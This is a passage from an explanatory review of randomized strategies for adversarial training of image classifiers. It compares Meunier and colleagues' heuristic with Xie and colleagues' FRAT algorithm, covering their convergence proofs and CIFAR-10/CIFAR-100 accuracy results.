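Meunier and colleagues also propose a version that replaces the strongest attack with a weighted average over random points in the admissible set. A parameter α controls how strongly the average favours points with higher losses. A small α brings the average close to the true maximum, but the bound on the sampling error contains the factor e^(M/α), which is about 22,000 for M = 1 and α = 0.1. Neither version trains the classifiers, so for CIFAR-10 the researchers use a heuristic that alternates between training several networks and adjusting their probabilities. This heuristic has no guarantee.

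*Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) randomises both sides in an algorithm called FRAT. The defender keeps a small set of networks. In each round, it trains them on altered images and multiplies each network's probability by a factor that shrinks as the network's loss grows. The attacker uses projected gradient descent with random noise added to every step, so repeated runs give different images, and the projection keeps every image within the bound.

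Xie and colleagues prove that a continuous-time version of FRAT approaches an equilibrium, with an error after time T roughly proportional to 1/T. The proof assumes that the defender starts with a continuous distribution of networks covering all possible weights. To reach the 1/T rate, Xie and colleagues also make the networks learn so slowly that their weights hardly change over the whole run. The convergence therefore comes almost entirely from adjusting the probabilities of the initial networks. In practice, FRAT uses two to four networks and relies on training them, a case the proof does not cover.

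The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 labels. The attack combines two gradient methods from AutoAttack. Boosted adversarial training is an earlier method that combines two networks.

| Training method | Networks | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, under attack | CIFAR-100, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
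| Boosted adversarial training | 2 | 80.6% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Heuristic of Meunier and colleagues | 4 | 79.2% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

FRAT gains 1.8 points over a single network on CIFAR-10, but each training step takes more than four times as long (3.19 seconds instead of 0.72). Meunier and colleagues' heuristic does slightly worse than a single network here, although they reported a gain of more than one point in their own tests. The benefit of randomising on CIFAR-10 remains uncertain because these differences are so small.

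Xie and colleagues define the primal-dual gap, which is zero exactly at an equilibrium, but they report only losses and accuracies in their main experiments. FRAT's higher accuracy shows that it found a better defence than the other methods did, but not how close that defence is to an equilibrium.
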